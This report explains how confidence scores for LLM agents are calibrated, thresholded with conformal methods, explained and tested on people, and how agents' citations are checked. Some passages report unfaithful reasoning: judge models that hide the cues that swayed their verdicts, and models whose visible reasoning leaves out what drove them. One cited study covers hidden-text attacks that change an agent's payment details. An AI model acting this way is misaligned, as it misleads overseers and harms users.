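The alternatives were to ask the model whether its run had succeeded, or to repeat the run three times and compare the runs. One simple comparison divides the number of action types that two runs share by the total number of types used in either run. If one run looks up the order, reads the policy and pays, and another looks up the order, reads the policy and asks a question, they share two of four types and the score is 0.5. Across the 20 combinations of model and task set, the average AUROC was 0.628 for token probabilities, 0.691 for self-assessment and 0.705 for comparing actions. These averages overstate how well all three approaches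 performed, because they use whichever variant did best in each combination. Self-assessment takes one extra call to the model, so it is a sensible starting point for a team without labelled runs.

Other calibrators learn from what the agent did instead of from its token probabilities. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the text of the run and features such as the number of edits, repeated actions and error messages. It was trained on partial runs paired with their final outcomes, so that it could stop a run once success or failure seemed clear. On one coding benchmark, it stopped about 35% of runs and predicted their outcomes with 95% accuracy, although its training data included no runs from the agent being tested. However, some features compared the agent's work with a known solution, which a shop would not have, and the training data included other agents' runs on the same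 benchmark.

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, trained a small neural network to turn the text of an agent's actions and their results into a point $z$, placed so that successful and failed runs of the same task lie far apart. For a new task, the system needs a few labelled runs. It averages the successes into a point $z_+$ and the failures into a point $z_-$, then scores a new run by its distances $d$ to the two:

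$$c=\frac{e^{-d(z,z_+)}}{e^{-d(z,z_+)}+e^{-d(z,z_-)}}.$$

With about 33 labelled runs per task, the network's AUROC was between 0.777 and 0.950 across three benchmarks and three models. After training on runs from two models, it averaged 0.835 on runs from another model. These figures measure how well it separates successful and failed attempts at the same task, the ability that Hathidara found hard to improve through training. But Gill and colleagues included only tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and the method needs earlier attempts at the same task. It therefore suits training and testing, where agents repeat tasks many times, better than a shop, where customers keep sending new requests.

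### When the model or the tools change

Zhang and colleagues changed the task in their transfer tests but kept the same model. A company that replaces its agent's model needs to know whether the old calibrator still works. Cao (2026) studied this in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* by training a predictor on data from some of ten coding agents and testing it on the others. The predictor was similar to EarlyEval and had no access to reference solutions.

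The calibrator's errors were similar for most new agents, with a median difference between two agents of 0.02 for predictions of success and 0.04 for predictions of failure. The two outliers were GPT-5-mini, for which confidence in success was off by 0.14, and Claude Opus 4.6, for which confidence in failure was off by 0.11. These errors persisted when Cao changed the training agents, the tasks and the cutoff, and after a correction for the new agent's success rate.

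New tools can have a similar effect. Bouchard and Chauhan report that Xuan and colleagues (2026) found that tools for gathering evidence made agents overconfident, while tools for checking results could reduce the problem. A calibrator trained before a team adds web search may therefore give scores that are too high afterwards.

A small check can reveal errors as large as the one for GPT-5-mini. Among 50 accepted runs with an average score of 0.95, two or three should fail if the scores are accurate, and nine or ten if the scores are 0.14 too high.

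## Choosing a cutoff: routing consumer complaints

A team with a confidence score still has to decide how high the score must be for a result to take effect without review. If it picks a round number such as 0.8, it won't know how many errors will get through or how much work will be left for reviewers. Snowflake's *Measure, Don't Guess* shows how to choose the cutoff from data, using consumers' complaints about financial companies to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US government agency.

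Snowflake sells data software, and the model in the experiment, Snowflake Decision, is its own product. The model picks an answer from a fixed list and returns a probability for each option along with a confidence score. It makes a single choice, so it isn't an agent, but an agent could use it for one step of a task. In the experiment, it sorted each complaint into one of seven categories: mortgages, student loans, credit cards, bank accounts, money transfers, debt collection and credit reporting.

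### Three sets of complaints

Snowflake removed duplicates and split the complaints by date. It used 300 complaints from 2015 to 2019 to test whether the scores were informative. In the highest range of scores, 138 of 141 answers matched the category on record, compared with 120 of the other 159.

Snowflake used another 300 complaints, from 2019 to 2022, to choose the cutoff. It had decided beforehand to require at least 100 accepted complaints and an error rate of at most 5% among them. It chose 0.905787, the cutoff that accepted the most complaints while meeting both conditions. This cutoff accepted 131 complaints, of which 6 (4.58%) were wrongly categorised.

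Six errors are too few to estimate the error rate reliably. The 95% upper limit for the true rate would be nearly 9%, and even that is optimistic, because Snowflake chose the cutoff because it did well on these same complaints. Snowflake then tested the cutoff, unchanged, on 3,000 complaints from July 2022 to February 2024. This time it required the upper limit itself to be below 5%.

| Cutoff | Accepted | Errors among accepted | Error rate among accepted | Sent to review |
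|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accept everything) | 3,000 (100%) | 362 | 12.1% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2,340 (78.0%) | 158 | 6.75% | 660 (22.0%) |
| 0.906 | 1,524 (50.8%) | 55 | 3.61% | 1,476 (49.2%) |

The chosen cutoff passed, with an upper limit of 4.50%. A cutoff of 0.8 would have failed, with an upper limit of 7.67%. But under the chosen cutoff, reviewers would have had to read 1,476 complaints, almost half the total, and the model had already categorised 1,169 of them correctly.

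Nobody independently checked the recorded categories, so an "error" here means only that the model disagreed with the record. Some complaints fit two categories, such as one about a debt collector pursuing a credit card debt. The model may also have seen some of these public complaints in training. The error rates depend on these factors, but the method for choosing a cutoff doesn't.

The mix of complaints also changed, with credit reporting rising from 32.7% of the first set to 60.7% of the test. The cutoff still met its target, but Snowflake used the same cutoff for all seven categories, and the overall error rate can be low even when one category's is high. If student loans made up 5% of the accepted complaints, or 76, the model could get 55 of them wrong and still have an overall error rate of 3.61%.

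### Error rate against coverage

Coverage is the share of cases accepted without review. Accepting cases from the highest score down gives an error rate at each level of coverage, and the risk–coverage curve plots that error rate against coverage. In Snowflake's test, the error rate was 3.61% at 50.8% coverage, 6.75% at 78.0%, and 12.1% when every case was accepted.

If the scores contained no information, the curve would be flat at about 12.1%. With a perfect ranking, the error rate would stay at zero until only the wrong answers were left. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases that any method must withhold to bring an error rate $\mu$ down to a target $\alpha$:

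$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

For Snowflake's figures, this is $(0.121-0.036)/(1-0.036)\approx 8.8\%$. The actual share was 49.2%. Recalibration can't reduce the difference, which comes from imperfect discrimination.

The curve shows the average error rate for all accepted complaints, which can be misleading when choosing a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff from 0.906 to 0.8 adds 816 complaints, of which 103 (12.6%) are errors. That is almost twice the average error rate of 6.75% at the lower cutoff. Whether to accept these added complaints depends on their 12.6% error rate and on how serious an error is.

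### A cutoff from costs

Suppose a review costs $R$, an error that gets through costs $E$, and reviewers catch every error. If the score $c$ is calibrated, accepting a case has an expected cost of $(1-c)E$, while reviewing it costs $R$. Accepting is cheaper when $(1-c)E<R$, so the break-even cutoff is

$$c^*=1-\frac{R}{E}.$$

If a review costs 4 dollars and an error costs 40 dollars, the cutoff is 0.90. If an error costs 4,000 dollars, the cutoff is 0.999. The table applies these costs to Snowflake's 3,000 test complaints.

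| Rule | Total cost in dollars, 40 per error | Total cost in dollars, 4,000 per error |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 14,480 | 1,448,000 |
| Cutoff of 0.8 | 8,960 | 634,640 |
| Cutoff of 0.906 | 8,104 | 225,904 |
| Review everything | 12,000 | 12,000 |

When each error costs $40, Snowflake's cutoff is the cheapest of the four rules. It happens to be close to the break-even value of 0.90, but Snowflake chose it to meet a 5% limit. When each error costs $4,000, the same cutoff costs almost 19 times as much as having people read every complaint.

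Reviewers miss some errors. If the share they miss is $m$, the cutoff becomes $1-R/\bigl((1-m)E\bigr)$. If each error costs 40 dollars and reviewers miss one in five, the cutoff falls from 0.90 to 0.875, because a less reliable review is worth less.

The formula also requires a score that is calibrated near the cutoff. Snowflake's score was roughly calibrated in that range, since 87.4% of the answers scored between 0.8 and 0.906 matched the record.

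### Can anyone verify a score of 0.999?

To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, a firm needs 2,995 accepted cases in a row without an error. Even a model with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass this test only 22% of the time.

The labels would have to be nearly perfect too. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect model will appear to make about three errors in a test of this size. Snowflake's categories were unchecked, so they could not support such a claim no matter how many complaints it used.

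Even a passed test would apply only to the average failure rate of the accepted cases. The break-even rule applies to the cases right at the cutoff, which usually fail more often than the other accepted cases, and there may be only a handful of them.

Most firms can't check whether a model's confidence score of 0.999 is accurate. A large bank with millions of similar transactions and reliable records of which ones went wrong might be able to. A firm that makes 50 such decisions a month would need five years to collect enough of them, and would probably have replaced the model by then.

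### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that return a set of possible answers guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, even if the model's scores are not calibrated. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) describes the usual version, split conformal prediction.

For the complaints, it could work as follows. Take 300 complaints with known categories, and for each one calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right category. A high value means that the right answer surprised the model. Sort the values. To miss the right category at most 10% of the time, take the value in position

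$$\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil=\lceil0.9\times301\rceil=271.$$

Suppose this value is 0.85. The set for a new complaint then contains every category with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model assigns credit reporting a probability of 0.92, the set contains only that category. If it assigns 0.5 to debt collection and 0.4 to credit card, the set contains both, and the complaint can go to a person.

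The guarantee depends on the new complaint resembling the 300 old ones. If it does, its value is equally likely to take any of the 301 positions in the combined ranking. The method misses the right category only if the value lands in one of the top 30 positions, which has a probability of $30/301$, just under 10%.

This holds on average over all complaints, including those with several categories in the set. Among complaints with only one category in the set, which a firm would accept without review, the error rate can be higher than 10%.

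### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control applies the same idea directly to a cutoff. The firm sets a budget $\alpha$ for the share of cases that are both accepted and wrong. It then takes the lowest cutoff $t$ for which

$$\frac{k(t)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where $k(t)$ is the number of accepted errors among the $n$ calibration cases. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next case is an error.

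A budget of 2.5% allows six accepted errors among Snowflake's 300 selection complaints, since $7/301\approx2.3\%$, but not seven, since $8/301\approx2.7\%$. This gives the same cutoff that Snowflake chose. In the test, 55 of 3,000 complaints (1.8%) were accepted and wrong, which is within the budget.

A budget of this kind is easy to misread because it limits errors as a share of all complaints, not just the accepted ones. *ProbeID* (2026), a paper on checking the identity of agents' tools, points out that the error rate among accepted cases can be as high as the budget divided by the share accepted. With a budget of 2.5%, a firm that accepted half its complaints could be wrong on 5% of those, and a cautious firm that accepted only one in 20 could be wrong on half of them.

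*Pause and Reflect* (2026) notes that the guarantee is also an average over both possible calibration samples and new cases, so an unlucky sample can produce a cutoff that is too low. Kotte uses a stricter version that limits the error rate among accepted cases and holds with a chosen probability, such as 90%, but it needs more data.

Even the weaker guarantee requires a minimum number of calibration cases. With $n$ cases, the smallest budget it can certify is $1/(n+1)$, so a budget of 0.1% requires at least 999. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) met this limit in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, a study of attacks that use hidden text to change an agent's tool calls, for example by replacing the account number in a payment. They wanted a separate budget for each type of field. For recipients, accounts and similar targets, they had 145 to 531 calibration fields per model, enough for a budget of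 1%. For passwords and other credentials, they had at most 22, so the smallest possible budget averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model.

Targets made up about 12% of the fields, so a single budget of 1% for all fields could be met even with harmful changes to about 8% of the targets.

### Applying the method to agents

All of these guarantees assume that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. Separate complaints from the same period roughly meet this assumption, but steps in an agent's run depend on earlier steps. A thousand steps from 50 runs therefore contain much less information than a thousand independent cases. A cutoff that blocks an action can also put the agent in a situation that never occurred in the calibration runs.

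*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each action, a trained model estimates the risk that the action would cause harm, such as sending money or granting a permission by mistake. Conformal risk control sets the highest estimated risk at which the agent may act on its own. If the estimate is higher, another model's output determines whether the system asks the user, has the agent reconsider or aborts.

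To reduce the dependence between steps, Feng and colleagues kept blocks of steps from the same run together when they split the data. They also propose weighting the calibration cases to match real use. If an app accounts for 10% of the calibration steps but 30% of a user's activity, its steps count three times as much. Both methods help, but weighting can correct only for differences that have been measured.

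On 150 tasks designed to provoke harm, the harm rate with CORA was 4.37%, slightly higher than the 3.58% of AutoGLM, a phone agent running without it. CORA did much better at responding correctly to the task as a whole (79.8% against 44.4%), but it intervened unnecessarily in 19.2% of cases. On 150 harmless tasks, the rate of unnecessary intervention fell to 0.42%. On the public benchmark MobileRisk, CORA caught 76% of the unsafe cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones.

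The formula in Feng and colleagues' paper limits the share of all proposed actions that are harmful and go ahead. With a budget of 1%, if the agent carries out only half of its proposals, up to 2% of the actions it takes could be harmful. The paper says this budget keeps harmful actions to 1% of those the agent takes on its own, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.

When each step has a separate guarantee, the error rates can also add up, because the steps may fail in different runs. Li therefore divides the allowed error among them. Keeping the total at 5% over 20 steps leaves each step 0.25%, which requires at least 399 calibration cases per step. Li tested a chain of two steps, in which a model classified network traffic and then identified the type of attack. The target was for both sets to contain the right answer 90% of the time, and on average they did so 92.7% of the time.

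Treating a whole run as one case avoids the dependence between steps. But it leaves far fewer cases, and a score for a finished run comes too late to stop a payment made halfway through.

### When the cases change after the cutoff is set

Snowflake's cutoff still worked after the mix of complaints changed, but a firm can't count on this. When Kotte moved cutoffs from one dataset to another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers.

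When Li applied a traffic classifier to data from a different network, its sets missed the right answer 100% of the time, even where the model's top choice was right in 78% of cases. Almost all the sets were empty because no answer met the old cutoff. Empty sets are at least a visible warning. A system that sends these cases to a person would fail safely, though it would send nearly every case.

Another approach is to move the cutoff as results come in. Kotte found that this lowered the share of violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually, but did not help in the 14 failed transfers. However, the update rule as printed lowers the cutoff after an error, which is the wrong direction, so the negative result may be weak evidence about adaptive cutoffs in general.

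Any such method depends on knowing how the accepted cases turned out, but nobody reviews those cases. A firm can solve this by checking a random sample. At Snowflake's error rate, 200 accepted complaints should contain about seven errors, so finding 15 would be a good reason to choose a new cutoff.

### Equal risk does not mean equal need to intervene

The break-even formula assigns the same cost to every error, but some of an agent's errors are harder to undo than others. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with emailing the wrong recipient, which may be irreversible.

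What matters is how much an intervention would improve the outcome. Lin and colleagues define the intervention advantage of an action $i$, such as asking an employee, after the run so far, $h_t$, as

$$A_i(h_t)=\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{do}(i),h_t]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{continue},h_t].$$

Here $U$ is the value of the final outcome and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes expected value. If $U$ includes the cost of intervening, the agent should hand over whenever the advantage is positive.

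Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of opening the wrong file and a 10% chance of misdirecting an email. Asking an employee costs 4 dollars each time and prevents the error. Opening the wrong file wastes 10 cents, so the expected saving from asking is $0.1\times0.10-4=-3.99$ dollars. Misdirecting the email would cost 400 dollars, so the expected saving is $0.1\times400-4=36$ dollars. The agent should open the file without asking, but ask before sending the email.

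*AgentAbstain* (2026) points out that an agent may discover a reason to stop only while using its tools, and that apologizing afterwards doesn't reverse an action. The check therefore has to come before the email goes out. *Beyond Top-K* (Singh and Pandey, 2026) suggests setting cutoffs for search results according to what the agent intends to do with them. Depending on the score, the agent would act, add a caveat, ask a question, hand over or decline.

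Sometimes an intervention is useless because the run is already lost. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, studied this by replaying runs of the text game ALFWorld up to a certain point and then trying three options: let the agent continue, hand over to an expert or give up. Where the estimated risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and giving up in 48%, so the score was no help in choosing between them. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve the decisions based on it.

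Zhang and colleagues then trained a controller on the results of all three options and tested it on 300 new games, in which it could hand over to GPT-5.4. A controller based on the risk of failure handed over 48% of the games, and 37% succeeded. The new controller handed over 35%, and 45% succeeded. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from choosing better moments to hand over and how much from changes in how often, or on which games, it gave up. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer.

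This kind of training requires trying several options from the same point, which is easy in a game but not with real refunds. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) instead recommends a small pilot to estimate how often an intervention rescues a failing run and how often it disrupts a successful one. Whether intervening helps overall also depends on how often the agent already succeeds. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, and interventions rescue 20% of its failing runs but disrupt 10% of its successful ones, intervening in every run would rescue 4 runs in 100 and disrupt 8.

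A firm can also make errors easier to undo. If the refund shop holds large payments for a day so that an employee can cancel them, an error that would have cost 4,000 dollars might cost 40. The break-even cutoff then falls from 0.999 to 0.90, a level the shop can test with a few hundred cases.

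## Explaining a low score: a commercial platform that scores each step

An employee who receives a refund case with a confidence score of 0.62 can't tell from that number whether to check the receipt, the order record or the reply. The company Meibel has a platform for running AI agents that scores each of these separately. Its documentation describes 15 scoring modules, each measuring one aspect of quality, such as whether an answer agrees with its sources. A team chooses which modules to switch on, and the platform runs each one only on the steps it suits.

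Some modules use a language model as a judge. The judge receives the input and output of a step, applies a rubric (a set of criteria for each band of scores) and gives a whole-number score from 0 to 10 with a written reason. According to Meibel's *Get a scoring job*, the modules for correctness, coherence and faithfulness work this way. Other modules calculate a statistic between 0 and 1 from a measure such as agreement between repeated answers, overlap between an answer and the text the agent retrieved, or the confidence of the optical character recognition (OCR) software that reads scanned documents.

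Neither number is the probability that an answer is correct. A faithfulness score of 7 places an answer in a band of the rubric, but 50% or 95% of answers with that score could be correct. Meibel warns that a judged 7 and a statistical 0.7 are not interchangeable, and says the platform never averages across the two scales.

### One request, three possible faults

Suppose a customer sends the refund shop a photo of a paper receipt and asks how much they will get back. The agent reads the order number from the photo, looks up the order in the database and writes a reply. The table gives invented scores for three runs, each with a different fault. The last column is the average after dividing the 0–10 scores by 10.

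| Fault | OCR confidence for the receipt (0–1) | Correctness of the query (0–10) | Faithfulness of the reply (0–10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The photo is blurred and the agent misreads the order number | 0.30 | 9 | 9 | 0.70 |
| The query fetches the full price instead of the discounted one | 0.90 | 3 | 9 | 0.70 |
| The reply promises €80 although the database returned €60 | 0.90 | 9 | 3 | 0.70 |

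The average is the same in all three cases, but each needs a different fix. If the photo is blurred, the customer has to send a clearer one. If the query ignores discounts, someone has to correct it. If only the reply is wrong, the agent can rewrite it from the data it already has.

The two high scores in the run with the blurred photo are easy to misread because the error carries into later steps. A judge that is given only one step can rate it only against that step's input, so the query and the reply both get a 9 despite the wrong order number. The employee should therefore start with the earliest low score.

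Meibel's reference pages for developers seem to contradict the rule against averaging. The page *Get agent scoring summary* defines an "aggregate score" as the average across all completed scoring jobs, but doesn't explain how it combines the two scales. If it were a plain average of the raw numbers, the OCR score would hardly affect it. The blurred photo would lower the average from 6.3 to 6.1, while the faulty query would lower it to 4.3. The summary also lists a separate average for each module, and these are safer to use.

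### Scores that arrive after the action

When the agent finishes a step, the platform starts a background scoring job for each module that applies, and the agent carries on without waiting. This keeps the agent fast, but a score can't stop an action the agent has already taken. If the agent misreads the receipt and pays the refund two seconds later, the low OCR score may arrive after the payment.

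The shop could itself hold each payment until the relevant scores arrive and then apply a cutoff. Its rule would have to cover missing scores too, because a scoring job can fail or never run. A payment without an OCR score should go to an employee.

Background scoring is enough to monitor an agent over time. If the average OCR score drops in the week after the shop changes its scanning software, someone can investigate even though no single score stopped a payment. Meibel recommends its combined scores for this and for comparing two versions of an agent.

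### What a test of the scores would need

Meibel's documentation reports no test of the scores against outcomes. The company says it maintains the calibration of each module, and its example settings include a calibration file for the OCR score, but the documentation gives no error rates.

*Confidence percentages are theater* (2026), an opinion piece from Unless, another software vendor, suggests asking a vendor which questions with known answers it tested its scores on, how often it repeats the test, what happens to the score when the underlying content changes, and whether a customer can look up why the system gave a wrong answer. These are good questions, though Unless has a commercial interest in them because it sells a product built around audit trails.

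A test of step scores should establish whether low scores predict failed runs and whether they identify the step that went wrong. To check whether they predict failure, a team needs runs whose outcomes someone judged without seeing the scores. It can then calculate each module's AUROC and compare it with that of a step counter, which ranked runs better than the agents' own estimates did in ALFWorld.

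To check whether the scores point to the right step, people have to read failed runs and mark the earliest mistake in each. In a run with three steps, choosing a step at random finds the mistake a third of the time, so choosing the step with the lowest score should do clearly better. If it finds the mistake in 60 of 100 failed runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is roughly 50% to 70%.

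The test should also count false alarms, because they add up across modules. If each of 15 modules wrongly flagged 5% of good runs, independently of the others, 54% of good runs would have at least one flag.

### Explaining which evidence conflicts

An explanation of a low score can name the step, the source of uncertainty or the conflicting evidence. "The reply scored 3 for faithfulness" shows the employee which step to check. "The shop's data is unreliable" names one of the five sources of uncertainty, which narrows the possible remedies. "The receipt shows €80 and the order record shows €60" gives the employee two figures to compare.

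Meibel scores each step, so users can see directly which one scored low. The scores are weaker evidence of why that step is uncertain. A low OCR score suggests unreliable data, but disagreement between repeated answers could come from an ambiguous request or from missing knowledge. A judge's written reason may mention conflicting evidence, but only if the judge detects it.

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduced CLUE, a method designed to find such conflicts. A model receives a claim and two pieces of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. CLUE measures the model's uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities for the three verdicts.

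CLUE then looks for the passages behind that uncertainty. It uses the model's attention weights, which control how strongly each word affects the processing of the others, to find pairs of closely linked passages, either between the claim and the evidence or between the two pieces of evidence. Another model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE then prompts the first model to explain how the three most important pairs affect its certainty. A second version of CLUE also steers the model's attention towards these passages while it writes the explanation.

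To test whether the explanations reflect the model's actual uncertainty, Sun and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the input, measured how much each one changed the entropy, and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. Faithful explanations should be more likely to mention words that change the entropy more. With an ordinary prompt, the correlation between a word's effect on entropy and its mention in the explanation was slightly negative for all three models on both datasets, between −0.13 and −0.03. It rose to between 0.005 and 0.089 when the prompt included CLUE's passages, and to between 0.020 and 0.102 when attention steering was added.

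The improvement is consistent but small. Even a correlation of 0.102 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how much the words changed the entropy. On average, the explanations mentioned at most 44% of the selected pairs. The models had 9 to 14 billion parameters, and Sun and colleagues expect larger ones to do better.

Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from the ordinary prompt and one from each of the two versions of CLUE. A CLUE explanation ranked first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68%. These figures appear to combine the two versions, since the shares for CLUE and the ordinary prompt add up to about 100%. If so, random ranking would put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time, so the evidence that people preferred CLUE is weak.

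An example from a later experiment shows how the method can go wrong. The claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as people had invested in building it, and the model judged it false with 31% certainty. CLUE's explanation presented a headline and two words from that same headline as conflicting evidence. The headline denied that a professor had said this, which made the model more certain that the claim was false, but CLUE cited the words "never generate" as support for the claim.

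### Is the written reason the real reason?

A judge model can write a plausible reason that had no influence on its score. Researchers test for this by changing an irrelevant detail and checking whether the verdict changes and whether the written justification mentions the detail. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled each response with a date of 2025 or 1950. On the LitBench dataset, swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% towards the response labelled as new, and Gemini's by 4%. The justifications never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also found that justifications rarely acknowledged such cues, even when the verdicts changed sharply, although those from open models such as Gemma and Qwen occasionally did.

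Meibel's judges follow a rubric. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found that a rubric can make judges more easily swayed by irrelevant qualities such as length. They had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare pairs of summaries, after padding one summary in each pair with redundant text. The padding moved 4 to 11% of verdicts towards the longer summary when the judges had no rubric, and 9 to 14% when a rubric told them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. They saw a similar effect when they made one summary sound more confident without changing its facts.

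Collecting the evidence first worked much better. The judge had to write notes with quotations for each criterion, then score from those notes alone, without changing them. Padding then changed at most 2% of verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and their judges compared two texts instead of rating one, so the figures may not carry over to a platform like Meibel's. A team can test its own judge in the same way, for example by padding a reply and scoring it again.

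Model judges may also discourage agents from expressing uncertainty. Lee and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Tapwal and colleagues, found that model judges penalised such expressions while people did not. A refund agent that correctly replied "I'm not sure which jacket you mean" could therefore get a lower score than one that guessed.

The agent's own account of its reasoning has the same weakness. Tapwal and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models often relied on hidden cues without mentioning them in their written reasoning, and Chen and colleagues (2025), who found the same in newer reasoning models. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves a judge with even less to examine.

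### When a true reason is incomplete

Even when an explanation gives a reason that did affect the result, addressing that reason may not be enough to change the result. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied explanations of requests denied under fixed rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the US had assets above the limit and already owned a suitable home, either of which rules out admission. Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the assets exceeded the limit, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be denied again because of the home.

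The condition for a useful explanation is simple to write down. Let $R_1,\dots,R_n$ be the smallest sets of facts that are each enough for a denial, leaving out what the person is asking for. Let $\Delta$ be the facts that the explanation cites and the person may change. Changing them can reverse the decision only if $\Delta$ contains at least one fact from every set:

$$\Delta\cap R_j\neq\varnothing \quad \text{for every } j.$$

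For the family, $R_1$ contains the assets and $R_2$ the home. An explanation that cites only the assets misses $R_2$.

Arunkumar scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models. Checking whether an explanation named a true reason for a denial predicted well whether it would help when there was only one reason (AUROC 0.93 for the smaller open models), but did no better than chance when there were several (0.49 across all models). Of 17,859 explanations that fully covered at least one true reason, 37% would still have left the person with a denial. The five frontier models did much better than most, with 92 to 99% of their explanations pointing to a change that could work.

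A low score for an agent can also have several causes. If the photo is blurred and the query ignores discounts, a clearer photo alone won't produce the right refund. Asking for every cause may help, since a similar request improved the explanations of every open model that had room to improve in Arunkumar's experiments. When judges were asked whether the reasons were correct, they approved nearly every explanation. A strong judge could spot the incomplete ones when it was asked whether acting on the explanation would work. The shop can check more directly by correcting the fault the judge named and running the step again.

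### How people respond to scores and explanations

A faithful explanation helps only if it improves the reader's judgement. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people and answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants read an answer with the model's explanation and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities.

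The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.746 and 0.781. The participants' estimates reached only 0.589 to 0.602. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about their errors that was missing from their explanations. Steyvers and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which a model's internal state distinguished true statements from false ones.

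Longer explanations, which had a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that could be due to chance. A judge's detailed written reason might therefore make a score more convincing without helping an employee decide whether to believe it.

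People's estimates became better calibrated and ranked the answers better when the wording matched the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" on low-confidence answers and "I am sure" on high-confidence ones. The researchers calculated this by selecting the matching cases from an experiment that had combined answers and wordings freely. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

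Scores for individual steps can also change how people check an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty scores, and the others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or a score for each word.

People who saw scores for each step clicked on source links in 32% of cases, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores. They also searched the web less often (25% against 34%). Scores for each word made people agree with the model more often (73% against 67%). People's answers were no more accurate with any type of score (62% to 65%) than without scores (66%). Each type of score had its own method and display, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of the differences.

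The steps in that study were parts of a written argument, and the participants were not medical professionals, so an employee who reviews refunds every day may respond differently to Meibel's scores. But a shop that introduces step scores should check whether its employees still open the receipt.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested CLUE's explanations on 208 people. Each participant saw eight claims, each with a model's verdict, its certainty and two pieces of evidence, and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, another saw an explanation of its verdict, and the rest saw only a restatement of the verdict and certainty. The researchers lightly edited the explanations by hand.

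| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The differences in how often people used the verdict were not statistically significant. People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than no explanation, but some found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing. The numerical score did seem to matter, since people used the verdict in 63% of cases when the model's certainty was high and in 47% when it was low.

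For 68% of their decisions, participants said they had relied on the evidence more than on anything else. Warren and colleagues put the documents in the same window as the verdict, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, people opened the links only 10 to 28% of the time. The refund shop could likewise show the photo of the receipt beside its OCR score.

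## Checking citations in research reports against their sources

Some agents search the web many times and then write a long report with a link after most statements. People open few links to outside sources, so it helps if a program checks the citations first.

In May 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting and consulting firm PwC published a test of this kind in *Cited but Not Verified*. They had agents running on 14 models write reports with citations on questions from two public collections, then compared each sentence with the page it cited.

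Suppose the owner of the refund shop asks for a report on returns, and it contains the sentence "Customers send back 30% of clothing bought online", followed by a link. The easiest check is whether the link opens. A broken address, a paywall or a timeout counts as a failure. The next is whether the page is on topic. A model judge compares the sentence with the page, and any article about clothing returns should pass, whatever figures it contains. The hardest check is citation support, which is whether the page backs up the claim in the sentence. The judge compares facts, numbers and dates, so an article that gives 20%, or gives 30% only for shoes, should fail.

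| Model | Link opens | Page on topic | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
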